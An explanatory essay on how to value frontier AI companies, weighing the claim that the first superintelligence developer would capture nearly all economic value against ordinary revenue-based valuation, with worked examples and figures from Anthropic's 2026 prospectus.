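# Would the first developers of superintelligence capture most economic value, or can AI companies be valued as ordinary businesses?

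## What frontier AI companies sell and how companies are valued

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. The best-known examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Google has a large, profitable older business, while Anthropic and OpenAI depend almost entirely on AI, and investors value them at many times their annual sales. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, reports that OpenAI raised money at a valuation of $852 billion in March 2026, with revenue of about $2 billion a month, and Anthropic at $965 billion in May, with sales running above $47 billion a year. When Anthropic filed to list its shares in October, Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, put its expected valuation at $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion.

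One defence of such prices is that present sales hardly matter. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, and the winner-takes-all claim is that the first developer or developers to build it would capture nearly all later economic value. If so, the value of a share in a frontier developer depends on the company's chance of building superintelligence first and on how much it would then gain. This year's subscription income matters mostly because it helps fund the attempt. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made an early version of this argument in 2019, before the company had earned any revenue. Brian Merchant recounts in a report for the AI Now Institute that Altman told an audience OpenAI would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn investors a return.

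The ordinary-business view is that investors can value an AI company from its revenue, costs and growth, as they would an airline or a software firm. People who hold this view don't necessarily think the shares are overpriced. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that models AI companies' finances by product and customer type, considers a $6 trillion valuation for Anthropic "a base-case possibility" if the company keeps executing well.

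So the two camps sometimes disagree about the result and always disagree about which calculation is relevant. Someone who believes the winner takes all can accept every line of an ordinary valuation and still object that it measures the wrong thing. Albergotti (2026), in *Is revenue the wrong way to value AI?*, makes the milder complaint that revenue and profit are weak evidence of who will win in the long run, partly because a company may charge less today to have more customers later. Both views can appear in one document. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as an attempt to sound like a normal company, by a company whose core plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors.

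### Where the money comes from and where it goes

These companies mainly sell model access: subscriptions for individuals, seats for a business's employees, and metered use, in which a customer's own software calls the model and the customer pays by volume. Peterson includes only these three channels, so a coding assistant counts if people pay for it through one of them. This excludes advertising, fees for installing AI systems, charges for a completed result, licences, royalties, and stakes in businesses that sell AI-assisted discoveries.

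AI companies charge for metered use by the token, a small unit of text or other data that a model reads or writes. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile written for investors, gives the company's prices. Sonnet 5.5, a faster model, costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. Opus 5.5 costs twice that, and Fable 5.1 costs $10 and $50. A job with 500,000 tokens read and 50,000 written therefore costs $1.50 on Sonnet, $3 on Opus and $7.50 on Fable. Individual subscriptions cost $20 to $200 a month, and a standard business seat costs $20 to $25.

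According to Sacra, metered use brought in 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions brought in 21 percent. The company's revenue therefore depends heavily on how much each customer uses its models. An AI agent repairing a large program may call the model many times for one request, so spending can grow without any new users. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters, but growth in use more than made up for it.

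Frontier AI companies' largest expense is computing. They use it for inference, which means running a trained model to serve users, and for training the next model and the experiments that lead up to it. The bill depends on contract terms as well as quantity. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that capacity rented at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. The next expense is staff, followed by the share of sales that cloud companies keep for bringing in customers. In 2025, Peterson notes, 47 percent of Anthropic's revenue passed through cloud marketplaces, which kept about 16 percent of those sales. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap. These partners also rent out the computing power and may develop rival models.

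### From revenue to a price

Suppose a developer called Marlow has $100 million in revenue in a year from selling model access. Inference for those customers costs $40 million, so Marlow's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, is 60 percent. From the remaining $60 million, it pays $30 million for training and research computing, $14 million for staff and offices, and $6 million in marketplace fees, which leaves an operating profit of $10 million.

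Marlow's gross margin of 60 percent makes it look more profitable than it is, because the margin leaves out the cost of training new models, which Marlow must do to keep its customers for long. Readers of real accounts also need to check what a ratio includes. Anthropic publishes its revenue per dollar of computing cost, but Sacra warns that this is not a gross margin, because the computing cost covers more than serving customers.

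Accounting choices can also change these figures without changing how much money a company makes. Marlow counts the full price that marketplace customers pay as revenue and the fee as a cost, as Peterson says Anthropic does. If Marlow counted only what it received after the fee, its revenue would be $94 million and its gross margin about 57 percent, but its operating profit would still be $10 million. AI companies appear to differ on this point, so comparing their revenue directly can be somewhat misleading.

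Fast-growing companies prefer to quote run-rate revenue, which is a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year. Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of metered sales by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription income, according to Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, quoted in Willison (2026). Suppose Marlow grew quickly and ended the year with $10 million of metered sales in its last 28 days and $3 million a month from subscriptions. Its run rate is $130 million plus $36 million, or $166 million, though it took in only $100 million over the whole year. Both figures are correct, but the run rate assumes that metered sales will stay at the level of the best four weeks so far, and metered customers can usually cut back whenever they like. According to an interview in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, outsiders do not know whether Anthropic's usage revenue will last.

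Shareholders ultimately get their return from cash, which is different from profit. Free cash flow is the cash left after operating costs, taxes and investment. Marlow pays $2 million in tax and, at the very end of the year, buys $15 million of servers. Accountants will spread the cost of the servers over later years, so it doesn't reduce this year's profit, but the cash has already been spent. Customers also owe Marlow $1 million that they haven't yet paid. Free cash flow is therefore $10 million minus $2 million, minus $15 million, minus $1 million, which is a shortfall of $8 million in a profitable year. Free cash flow can also be higher than profit. Tully reports that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic had a loss of about $80 billion under standard accounting rules but positive free cash flow of about $3.45 billion, because most of the loss came from revaluing notes that convert into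 shares.

A valuation adds up the free cash flow that a company will produce in future years, after reducing each year's amount to account for the wait and the risk. The discount rate determines how much each amount is reduced. A dollar that earns 15 percent a year grows to $1.15 after one year, about $1.32 after two and $4.05 after ten. An investor who requires a 15 percent annual return should therefore pay at most about 25 cents today ($1 divided by 4.05) for a dollar due in ten years. At 10 percent, a dollar grows to only $2.59 in ten years, so the same future dollar is worth about 39 cents today.

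The discount rate matters a great deal for companies whose profits are far in the future. Lowering it from 15 to 10 percent raises the present value of a dollar due in ten years by more than half. The present value of a dollar due in twenty years rises from 6 cents to 15. Investors who agree on a company's future sales can still disagree widely about its price if they use different discount rates.

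An analyst usually forecasts cash flow year by year for five or ten years, then assigns a single value, called the terminal value, to all the years after that. Suppose Marlow reaches $50 million of free cash flow in year ten and stays there. An investor who wants a 15 percent annual return would pay $333 million at that point, since 15 percent of $333 million is $50 million. That amount is worth about $82 million today. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the terminal value is $500 million in year ten, or about $193 million today. A belief about superintelligence would affect an ordinary valuation mostly through the terminal value, because the terminal value covers the years people know least about.

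### Value created, value captured and concentration

A technology can be worth trillions without making any one company worth trillions, but arguments about AI companies often overlook this. The value a technology creates is the whole gain to society, such as cheaper goods, better medicines and time saved. Value capture is the share of that gain that a firm, or all the makers combined, keeps as profit. Concentration describes how unevenly the makers divide what they capture. The leading firm's profit is the value created, times the makers' combined share, times the leader's portion of that share.

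The following cases are invented, with amounts per year.

| Case | Value created | Share the makers capture | Leader's portion of that | Leader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap utility, one dominant seller | $1,000 billion | 2.5% | 80% | $20 billion |
| Lucrative trade, many sellers | $1,000 billion | 40% | 5% | $20 billion |
| Small patented product | $50 billion | 50% | 80% | $20 billion |
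| Winner takes all | $1,000 billion | 90% | 90% | $810 billion |

The first three leaders earn the same amount for different reasons. The dominant seller of the cheap utility has beaten nearly all its rivals but still passes almost all the value on to its customers. The result resembles the winner-takes-all claim only when all three quantities are large.

The best-known estimate of how much innovators usually keep of the value they create comes from the economist William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004). To illustrate its model, suppose every firm can make a product for $10 and competition holds the price there. An inventor finds a way to make it for $6 and can keep a quarter of the saving. The inventor charges $7 and earns $1 on each sale, while buyers keep the other $3. The $1 shrinks as patents expire and imitators arrive. At the 20 percent yearly rate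 of erosion that Nordhaus assumed, about 37 cents would remain after five years.

Under this approach, innovators in American nonfarm business have captured an estimated 2.2 percent of the total gains from innovation since the Second World War, according to NBER's research summary *Who Gains from Innovation?*. According to the same summary, if the internet-era companies of the late 1990s could have kept 90 percent of the gains from their faster productivity growth, their value should have risen by about $6 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. If value is proportional to the share captured, a 2.2 percent share would have justified a rise of about $150 billion. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, blamed the stock bubble on investors overestimating the share of gains that innovators keep.

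The 2.2 percent figure deserves some caution. A commentator at Econlib (2004) could not follow how Nordhaus reached it and doubted that anyone should treat it as settled, but did not find a low number surprising, because corporate profits were only 10 or 15 percent of the economy and much of that was the normal return on plant and equipment. Nordhaus excludes normal returns, so a developer that earned only a fair return on hundreds of billions of dollars of investment would add nothing to the 2.2 percent and could still be a very valuable company. The figure is also an average, so it can't show how much AI developers in particular would keep. Nordhaus contrasts drug makers, which seem to keep a substantial part of what their products are worth, with farming, where productivity has soared without making farmers or equipment makers especially profitable. Whether AI will be more like drugs or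 farming is an open question.

Concentration is easier to observe, at least for now. The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI's Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* reports a share of revenue among start-ups only, which excludes Google. Two companies could hold 89 percent of a market in which nobody makes much money. Peterson separates the steps in a similar way, starting from what customers spend on AI software and services. A fraction of that spending reaches the companies that supply the models, and a fraction of those receipts goes to OpenAI and Anthropic. The rest may go to firms that own whatever else a product needs, such as factories or a sales network.

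All this suggests four steps for judging the price of a frontier developer. The first is to split the winner-takes-all claim into separate premises, since evidence for one may not support the next. The second is to do an ordinary valuation, which shows how much of the price model access could support and how much needs another explanation. The third is to test the premises that a technical lead would last, that it would bring large profits, and that shareholders would receive them. The last is to weight each outcome by its probability and combine them, so that a small chance of an enormous prize is neither ignored nor overstated.

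## State the winner-takes-all claim as premises that can be checked

The best-known version of the winner-takes-all claim comes from Sam Altman, who said that if OpenAI succeeded in building artificial general intelligence (AGI), "maybe we could capture the light cone of all future value in the universe". In physics, an event's light cone contains everything the event can ever affect. Connie Loizos, the journalist who interviewed Altman on stage in spring 2019, quoted the remark in TechCrunch that May. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter opposing OpenAI's plan to restructure, incorrectly dates it to 2020.

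Altman was describing a problem, though people often repeat the line as a sales pitch. He went on to say that no single group of investors should own so much, and OpenAI had just capped its investors' returns for roughly that reason. *The Windfall Clause* (2019), a proposal for AI firms to promise to share any extreme future profits, likewise treated enormous gains for "a very small number of actors" as one possible future.

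Altman has since said something close to the opposite. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, from October 2025, he said he did not expect "a winner-take-all market or even close to it", because OpenAI had many large and competent rivals. He expected AI to spread into every product, as the transistor did. The two remarks are compatible if the first was about the world after AGI and the second about the market for AI services before it. Even so, the 2019 remark does not establish Altman's settled view of what OpenAI's shares are worth.

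### The dispute between Baker and Anthropic

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast that "multiple people I trust" had told him of a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei had supposedly suggested that Anthropic could one day be "the only private company in the world". Anthropic disputes this second-hand quotation. Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, calling it "completely false", and *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the company's communications chief calling it "complete and utter nonsense". Baker thanked Douglas for "setting the record straight", but added that several serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the remark and believed it.

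Amodei replied to Baker at length on X but did not directly address the quotation, as the podcast's co-host David Sacks later pointed out. Amodei argued that AI "structurally" tends to concentrate power because of the scaling laws, the observed patterns in how models improve as developers train them with more computing power and data. He argued that freely downloadable models only somewhat reduce this concentration, because running them still takes chips, and the frontier developers have most of the chips. But according to Kahn, Amodei also said that a tendency towards concentration is very different from a future with only one or a few companies.

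So Amodei is on record as expecting concentration, but not as expecting only one company to survive. Even an authentic quotation to that effect would only show what one executive believed, so the claim needs an argument that doesn't depend on who makes it.

### The best case for the claim

The online essay *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* offers one of the fuller arguments. It assumes that people at Anthropic hold the disputed belief, but its reasoning doesn't depend on that.

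The argument starts with labour. A company that wants a thousand more engineers has to find them, hire them and wait while they learn the job. If AI can do the work, the company only needs more computing capacity. Suppose an engineer costs $300,000 a year and an AI system doing the same work uses $30,000 of computing. Then $300 million pays for 1,000 engineers or 10,000 copies of the system, and the copies can all start on the same day. Start-ups usually beat large companies by being smarter or quicker, and the essay argues that they lose this advantage once a company can become both by running more AI agents.

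Large organisations also tend to slow down as more people have to coordinate. Fast AI agents would ease that problem for everyone, but a commenter on the essay adds that copies of one developer's AI could probably coordinate better with each other than with a rival's AI, which would favour whoever runs the most copies.

AI labour can also do AI research, so the leader may pull further ahead if its models speed up work on their successors. A developer could keep its best model to itself and use it to design drugs or run businesses, and competitors in those markets couldn't rent the same model.

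The essay's conclusion depends on speed. An actor reaches "escape velocity" if its power becomes self-sustaining before threatened rivals have recognised the danger, organised and responded. Rivals usually unite eventually, as the United States and the Soviet Union did against Nazi Germany. According to the essay, a company might reach escape velocity if it grew from an ordinary business to tens of trillions of dollars in revenue in under four years, but this would be much less likely if the growth took ten years.

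The essay cites Anthropic's run-rate revenue as an early sign. It rose from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months, or about 39 percent a month. At that pace it would have reached about $127 billion by August, but it was $65 billion in mid-August, according to a Bloomberg story that Kahn cites. The slower rate of 11 percent a month is still extraordinary for a company of this size, but it fits poorly with the idea that growth feeds on itself. The company's sales were also still only about 0.05 percent of world output.

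### The five premises

For a shareholder in the first developer to receive nearly all later economic value, five things have to be true:

1. Superintelligence arrives within the investor's horizon, which means soon enough for the resulting profits to matter to today's price.
2. The leader's advantage lasts. Rivals do not build or copy something equivalent within a few months.
3. The advantage yields large profits, either because customers pay far more than the service costs to provide or because the developer earns the money itself by using the AI.
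4. The market that the AI reaches is a large part of the economy.
5. The owners keep the proceeds, after whatever governments, partners, employees and the company's own charter take.

Evidence can count against each premise separately. A rival matching the leader's best model within weeks would weaken the second premise but not the fourth. A steep windfall tax would weaken only the fifth.

Many people who talk about a winner mean something weaker, such as a few firms sharing most of the value. That makes the second premise easier to satisfy, because the group only has to stay ahead of everyone else, and an investor can buy shares in all of the firms without guessing which will lead. The third premise becomes harder to satisfy, because firms with similar models have a strong incentive to undercut one another.

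In another weaker version of the claim, one firm takes a large share of the gains but not nearly all of them. Suppose an investor pays $2 trillion for a whole company, the top of the range that Tully expected for Anthropic's listing, and wants a return of 15 percent a year. If the investor receives no cash for ten years, the company must be worth about $8.1 trillion by then, which requires free cash flow of about $1.2 trillion a year after that. No company has ever earned that much, yet it is only about 1 percent of today's world output of very roughly $120 trillion. A price of $2 trillion therefore doesn't require the winner-takes-all claim to be true. It could be justified even without superintelligence, if ordinary AI products became profitable enough.

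### When superintelligence might arrive

Two founders of Google DeepMind forecast in autumn 2026 when AGI would arrive. Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He uses the term for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can. Demis Hassabis expects AGI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). He has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

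Hassabis's standard is much higher than Legg's, since most people could not derive general relativity. Neither forecast is about superintelligence, which would have to far exceed both standards. The time between AGI and superintelligence could be short if AI systems greatly speed up AI research, or long if progress remains limited by chips and experiments.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) gives a much more sceptical forecast. Its bar is different and in some ways higher, because the AI must be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at or below the cost of human labour. The paper lists ten steps that all have to happen, including cheap, capable robots and a huge expansion of chip and power production, and estimates the chance of each step given the ones before. The estimates range from 16 to 95 percent, and their product is 0.4 percent.

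The same paper also used Anthropic's valuation as evidence. Suppose transformative AGI is worth $100 trillion a year, and Anthropic has a 10 percent chance of capturing 10 percent of that for ten years. Anthropic should then be worth $10 trillion before discounting. Its valuation at the time was about $4 billion, less than a thousandth of that, so investors evidently did not believe those assumptions. In May 2026 the valuation was $965 billion, nearly a tenth of the $10 trillion. This argument for scepticism is therefore much weaker now, although part of the higher valuation reflects the model access that Anthropic now sells.

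More recent doubts concern AI's effect on the economy. *The AGI Windfall Mirage* (Graylin, 2026) summarises an April 2026 survey by Karger and colleagues of economists, AI industry staff, policy researchers, experienced forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected American output to grow about 2.5 percent a year through 2030. Every group also thought slower scenarios were more likely than a "rapid" one, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even when told to assume the rapid scenario, the median AI expert forecast growth of 5.3 percent a year to 2050, and the median economist forecast 3.5 percent.

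Graylin treats these as small numbers, but 25 years of growth at 5.3 percent would make the economy about 3.6 times as large, compared with 1.9 times at 2.5 percent. The survey is evidence against explosive growth, but it is weaker evidence against arrival itself, because its rapid scenario includes physical work, which neither Legg's nor Hassabis's definition requires.

The discount rate determines how late superintelligence can arrive and still matter to today's price. At 15 percent a year, profits twenty years away add very little. An investor with a ten-year horizon who accepts something like Legg's or Hassabis's dates still has seven or eight years for the step from AGI to superintelligence. Better-than-even odds on the first premise are therefore defensible, but they depend on a judgement about that step, which neither forecast covers.

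### How much of the economy AI could reach

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, has published one of the largest market estimates. Its prospectus claims "the largest actionable total addressable market in human history", at $28.5 trillion. A total addressable market is the most revenue a company could earn if it won every possible customer. Reuters' *SpaceX conquered the stars, now eyes bigger opportunity in AI* (2026) describes it as a closely watched measure. Fortune (2026) breaks the estimate down into $370 billion for space, $1.6 trillion for connectivity and $26.5 trillion for AI. The AI figure includes $2.4 trillion for infrastructure, $760 billion for consumer subscriptions, $600 billion for advertising and $22.7 trillion for "enterprise applications". The estimate excludes China and Russia.

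So one line makes up four-fifths of the total. Graylin notes that the world spends only $5 trillion to $6 trillion a year on all information technology and software, and infers that most of the $22.7 trillion must be wages that AI would replace. Graylin estimates white-collar wages at about $30 trillion worldwide, while Anthropic puts knowledge work at over $40 trillion, or about a third of world output.

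If AI could do most of that work, the fourth premise would look fairly safe as a statement about how much of the economy AI reaches. But the figure does not measure the revenue AI developers would earn. Suppose a company pays 100 bookkeepers $60,000 each, or $6 million a year, and an AI system can do the same work with $300,000 of computing. A sole seller could charge nearly $6 million. If a second developer has a system about as good, it can offer the work for $3 million and still make a large profit. The first developer then offers $1 million, and the price keeps falling until it is near cost, say $400,000. AI has replaced $6 million of wages, and the winning seller has $400,000 of revenue. The bookkeepers' former employer keeps the other $5.6 million at first. Once its competitors have also replaced their bookkeepers with AI, most of that goes to customers through lower prices.

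Even a sole seller may not be able to charge as much as the old wage bill. Its price can't exceed the cost of hiring people, and bookkeepers who have lost their jobs may work for less. If they would accept $40,000, the most the seller can charge falls from $6 million to $4 million.

Lower prices lead people to buy more. In Graylin's example, AI lets bakeries make ten times as much bread, competition might cut the price of a loaf from $4 to 40 cents, and bread's contribution to measured output collapses. Total sales would stay the same if people bought all the extra loaves, but they won't, because they can only eat so much bread. It is much less clear that demand for software, analysis or research has a similar limit. When British yarn prices collapsed in the age of steam, cotton goods still grew to about half the value of the country's domestic exports by 1830, according to Christian Catalini,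 an economist at MIT. Anthropic gained more from higher use in 2026 than it lost by cutting its prices.

AI sellers' total revenue would be the new price of the work multiplied by the new quantity. Starting from Anthropic's figure of $40 trillion, if the price fell to a tenth of the old wage and the amount of work stayed the same, all AI sellers together would receive $4 trillion a year. If customers bought three times as much at that price, they would receive $12 trillion. At a fiftieth of the old wage, with five times as much work, they would again receive $4 trillion. These revenues are before the cost of computing.

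The market could also be larger than current wages suggest, because a superintelligence might do things that no amount of money can buy today, such as curing a disease that human researchers cannot cure. The strongest form of the winner-takes-all claim depends on something like this, because knowledge work at current prices is worth much less than the whole economy.

At the other extreme, the economist Daron Acemoglu has estimated that AI will raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. He multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI can profitably take over, about 4.6 percent, by the average cost saving on those tasks, about 14.4 percent. On $120 trillion of output, that comes to about $0.8 trillion a year. If AI could instead do all knowledge work, worth a third of output, at a tenth of the cost, the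 same calculation would give a gain of 30 percent, or $36 trillion a year. The method is only meant for small changes, so the second figure is very rough, but most of the gap between the two figures comes from different assumptions about what AI can do.

### What the premises imply together

If the five premises were independent, the chance that all of them hold would be the product of their separate chances. That is about 33 percent if each has an 80 percent chance, and about 3 percent if each has a 50 percent chance. Someone could therefore find every premise likely and still reasonably think the whole claim is probably false.

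This multiplication is easy to abuse, since a longer list of premises gives a smaller answer. Splitting each premise into two parts and giving each part 80 percent lowers the total from 33 percent to 11 percent, although nothing about the world has changed. To avoid this, each premise's probability should assume that the earlier ones are true. If two parts nearly always go together, the second should then get close to 100 percent.

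The five premises are connected. As Acemoglu's formula shows, if superintelligence arrives, the market it reaches is unlikely to be small. Rapid self-improvement would link several more premises, because it would make superintelligence arrive sooner, make the leader harder to catch and leave customers with fewer alternatives.

Suppose there is an even chance that self-improvement is rapid, and that each premise has an 80 percent chance of holding if it is and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. Each premise still has a 50 percent chance overall, as before. But the chance that all five hold is now half of 33 percent plus half of almost nothing, or about 16 percent. That is about five times what it would be if the premises were independent.

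Some links work in the other direction, with one premise making another less likely. If superintelligence is fairly easy to build, it will arrive sooner, but several developers may reach it at about the same time. Catalini argues that governments could also respond to the labs' success by bypassing the market through compulsory access or nationalisation, so the labs "need to be successful, but not too successful". In the example above, the first four premises have about a 21 percent chance of all being true. If owners then had only a 20 percent chance of keeping the proceeds, because gains that large would prompt a government to intervene, the chance of all five being true would fall from 16 percent to about 4 percent.

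## Read the company's accounts

An investor who gives the winner-takes-all claim a 16 percent chance should see an 84 percent chance of owning something closer to an ordinary company. Anthropic's accounts show what that company looks like today. They became public on October 26, 2026, in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus an American company files before selling shares to the public. An amendment a week later added third-quarter figures. The shares began trading on November 19, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

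Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the 2026 figures from the amended filing. The operating result is revenue minus operating costs, before interest, taxes, and gains or losses on financing.

| Period | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4,585 million | Loss of about $8,100 million |
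| First quarter of 2026 | $4,731 million | Loss of $1,667 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11,555 million | Profit of $974 million |
| First half of 2026 | $16,286 million | Loss of $693 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16,956 million | Loss of $567 million |

Auditors have checked only the full-year figures, so all the 2026 figures are unaudited. Articles from October often give $16.8 billion for the third quarter, a preliminary figure that Anthropic showed investors before it finished the accounts.

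The profit in the second quarter came mostly from sales growing much faster than computing costs. Lorica (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO* that Anthropic earned about 40 cents of revenue for every dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure in early 2025, and $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026. Over the year to that quarter, revenue grew 1,368 percent and computing costs grew 300 percent (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

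Part of that computing goes into training. A developer trains a model once and can then sell it to any number of people, so Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing can rise as it sells more, even if it earns no more on each token.

The operating profit lasted one quarter. Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing capacity rented under short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made about $1.4 billion. Its "adjusted" profit is higher, at $2.463 billion, because it also excludes roughly $1 billion of pay in shares. Excluding share pay is harder to defend, since employees would presumably want more cash without it, and every new share reduces existing owners' stakes. Nolan reports that even adjusted profit fell from 19 percent of revenue to 15 percent.

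### The $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was about five times its revenue, although its operating loss was only $693 million. Parekh attributes $72.4 billion of the net loss to a rise in the value of the company's convertible notes and similar instruments, and another $8.8 billion to related agreements to sell notes. Other items reduced the loss by about $1.1 billion.

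Suppose a company borrows $100 million and promises to repay the lender with 10 million shares. When a share is worth $10, the promise is worth $100 million. If the share price rises to $30, the company owes shares worth $300 million, and its accountants record a loss of $200 million. The company reports this loss because investors now think the company is worth more, even though it has paid out no cash.

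The same thing happened in the third quarter, when revaluations made up $21.9 billion of a $23.3 billion net loss, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Other shareholders bear a real cost, because the noteholders get their shares at an old, lower price. A valuation should reflect that cost by including the noteholders' shares in the share count. Subtracting the accounting loss as well would count the cost twice.

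Some of Anthropic's past losses, however, used up a lot of cash. Its net loss in 2025 was about $42 billion, including a non-cash financing charge of about $34 billion. Most of the other $8 billion was an operating loss, because the company spent far more on computing and staff than customers paid it.

### Run-rate revenue and recognised revenue

Recognised revenue is the amount accounting rules allow a company to count for services it has already delivered. It can be far below the run rate when sales are growing fast. Anthropic's run rate had passed $9 billion by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, but its recognised revenue for 2025 was about half that, because most of the year's sales came towards the end.

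A run rate can describe current revenue quite well. In May Anthropic (2026) announced a run rate above $47 billion, and its revenue for that quarter, annualized, was $46.2 billion. But its revenue for the twelve months to September 2026 was only about $35 billion, while Sacra estimates that its run rate reached $80 billion at the end of October. The offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). That is about 42 times its revenue for those twelve months and 19 times its October run rate.

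Run rates can also reveal a slowdown earlier than quarterly accounts. Recognised revenue grew 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third. Sacra estimates that the run rate rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October, an increase of only 23 percent in about three months. If the run rate stayed at $80 billion throughout the fourth quarter, revenue would be $20 billion, about 18 percent more than in the third.

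Sacra's figures are outside estimates, and sales may well have sped up since. Mowshowitz partly blamed the weak third quarter on a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals', and he expected growth to pick up again. Anthropic tells investors to expect slower growth, possibly much slower, as the business gets larger.

### Gross and net revenue

Anthropic, like the invented company Marlow, counts the full price as revenue when a customer buys its AI model Claude through a cloud marketplace. Accounting rules allow this for a "principal", the company that sets the price and is responsible for delivering the service. An agent, such as a hotel booking site, counts only its commission as revenue.

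Marketplace sales grew from 11 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 32 percent in 2024 and 47 percent in 2025, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese summary of Reuters' reporting on a draft prospectus. The marketplaces kept about $351 million, or 16 percent, of the roughly $2.16 billion in 2025 sales. Counting only what Anthropic received after these fees would have lowered its 2025 revenue by nearly 8 percent, to $4.234 billion.

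OpenAI has reportedly told its investors and staff that Anthropic's method inflates revenue by billions of dollars. This can't be true of 2025, when marketplace fees were well under half a billion dollars, but it is plausible for the 2026 run rate. Marketplaces handled 48 percent of revenue in the first half of the year, and if they still kept 16 percent of those sales, their fees on a $47 billion run rate would be about $3.6 billion a year. Comparisons of the two companies should allow for this, though Peterson found too little public information to put their revenue on the same basis. This 8 percent difference matters much less than the choice between the past year's revenue and the run rate, which differ by more than a factor of two.

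Anthropic's dependence on the marketplaces matters more. They accounted for 58 percent of the money customers owed Anthropic in mid-2026, so a dispute with one could delay payments even from satisfied customers. They also sell competing models and can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms.

### Operating profit and free cash flow

Anthropic's free cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026 despite its operating loss. Operations brought in $3.93 billion, according to Tully, and the company spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets.

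About $2.3 billion of the operating costs were share-based pay and donations that used no cash. The rest of the gap probably came from depreciation, interest and the timing of payments. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, mostly money it had just raised from investors, and interest on that money doesn't show that selling AI is profitable.

The $482 million is also low because Anthropic has mostly rented computing capacity, which spreads the cost over time as an operating expense. This may change, since according to Tully the company now plans in some cases to buy the chips and equip data centres that other companies run for it, which takes much more cash at the start.

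Leases can make free cash flow harder to interpret. Epoch AI describes a $34.5 billion arrangement in which a separate company borrows money, buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. If they repay the whole debt within five years, they must average $6.9 billion a year before interest, which is more than Anthropic's entire revenue in 2025. For some kinds of lease, American accounting rules count most of each payment as a financing cash flow, which the usual calculation of free cash flow leaves out. A reader therefore needs to check how the company classified its lease payments before treating free cash flow as money available to shareholders.

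### What the compute commitments add up to

Compute commitments are contracts to pay for computing capacity in future years. Published totals for Anthropic range from $441 billion to $895.4 billion, mostly because they count different things.

| Total | Origin | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $441 billion | Tully, from the October prospectus | The 70 percent of seven contracts, worth $630 billion together, that Anthropic cannot cancel |
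| $518 billion | Reuters, from a draft prospectus in September | Infrastructure obligations over about ten years, of which Anthropic cannot cancel, or must pay regardless of use, about 80 percent |
| About $800 billion | Parekh and Lorica, from the October prospectus | The sum of the individual deals, whatever their cancellation terms |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, in the November amendment | All purchase commitments and leases, including leases that have not started and deals signed after September |

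The two lowest totals are closer than they seem, since 80% of $518 billion is about $414 billion, which is close to Tully's $441 billion. The newest total is the most complete, but EconoTimes notes that about $213.8 billion of it is in contracts that include termination rights or depend on conditions Anthropic's suppliers or others have yet to meet. The remaining $682 billion or so is the nearest current equivalent to Tully's figure. Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under contracts with no fixed dollar amount, which it leaves out of the total.

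A contract's cancellation terms can matter more than its size. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic may pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion through 2029, at $3.1 billion a month, but either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. At any time, therefore, Anthropic is sure to owe only about $9 billion and can't be sure of having the capacity for more than three months.

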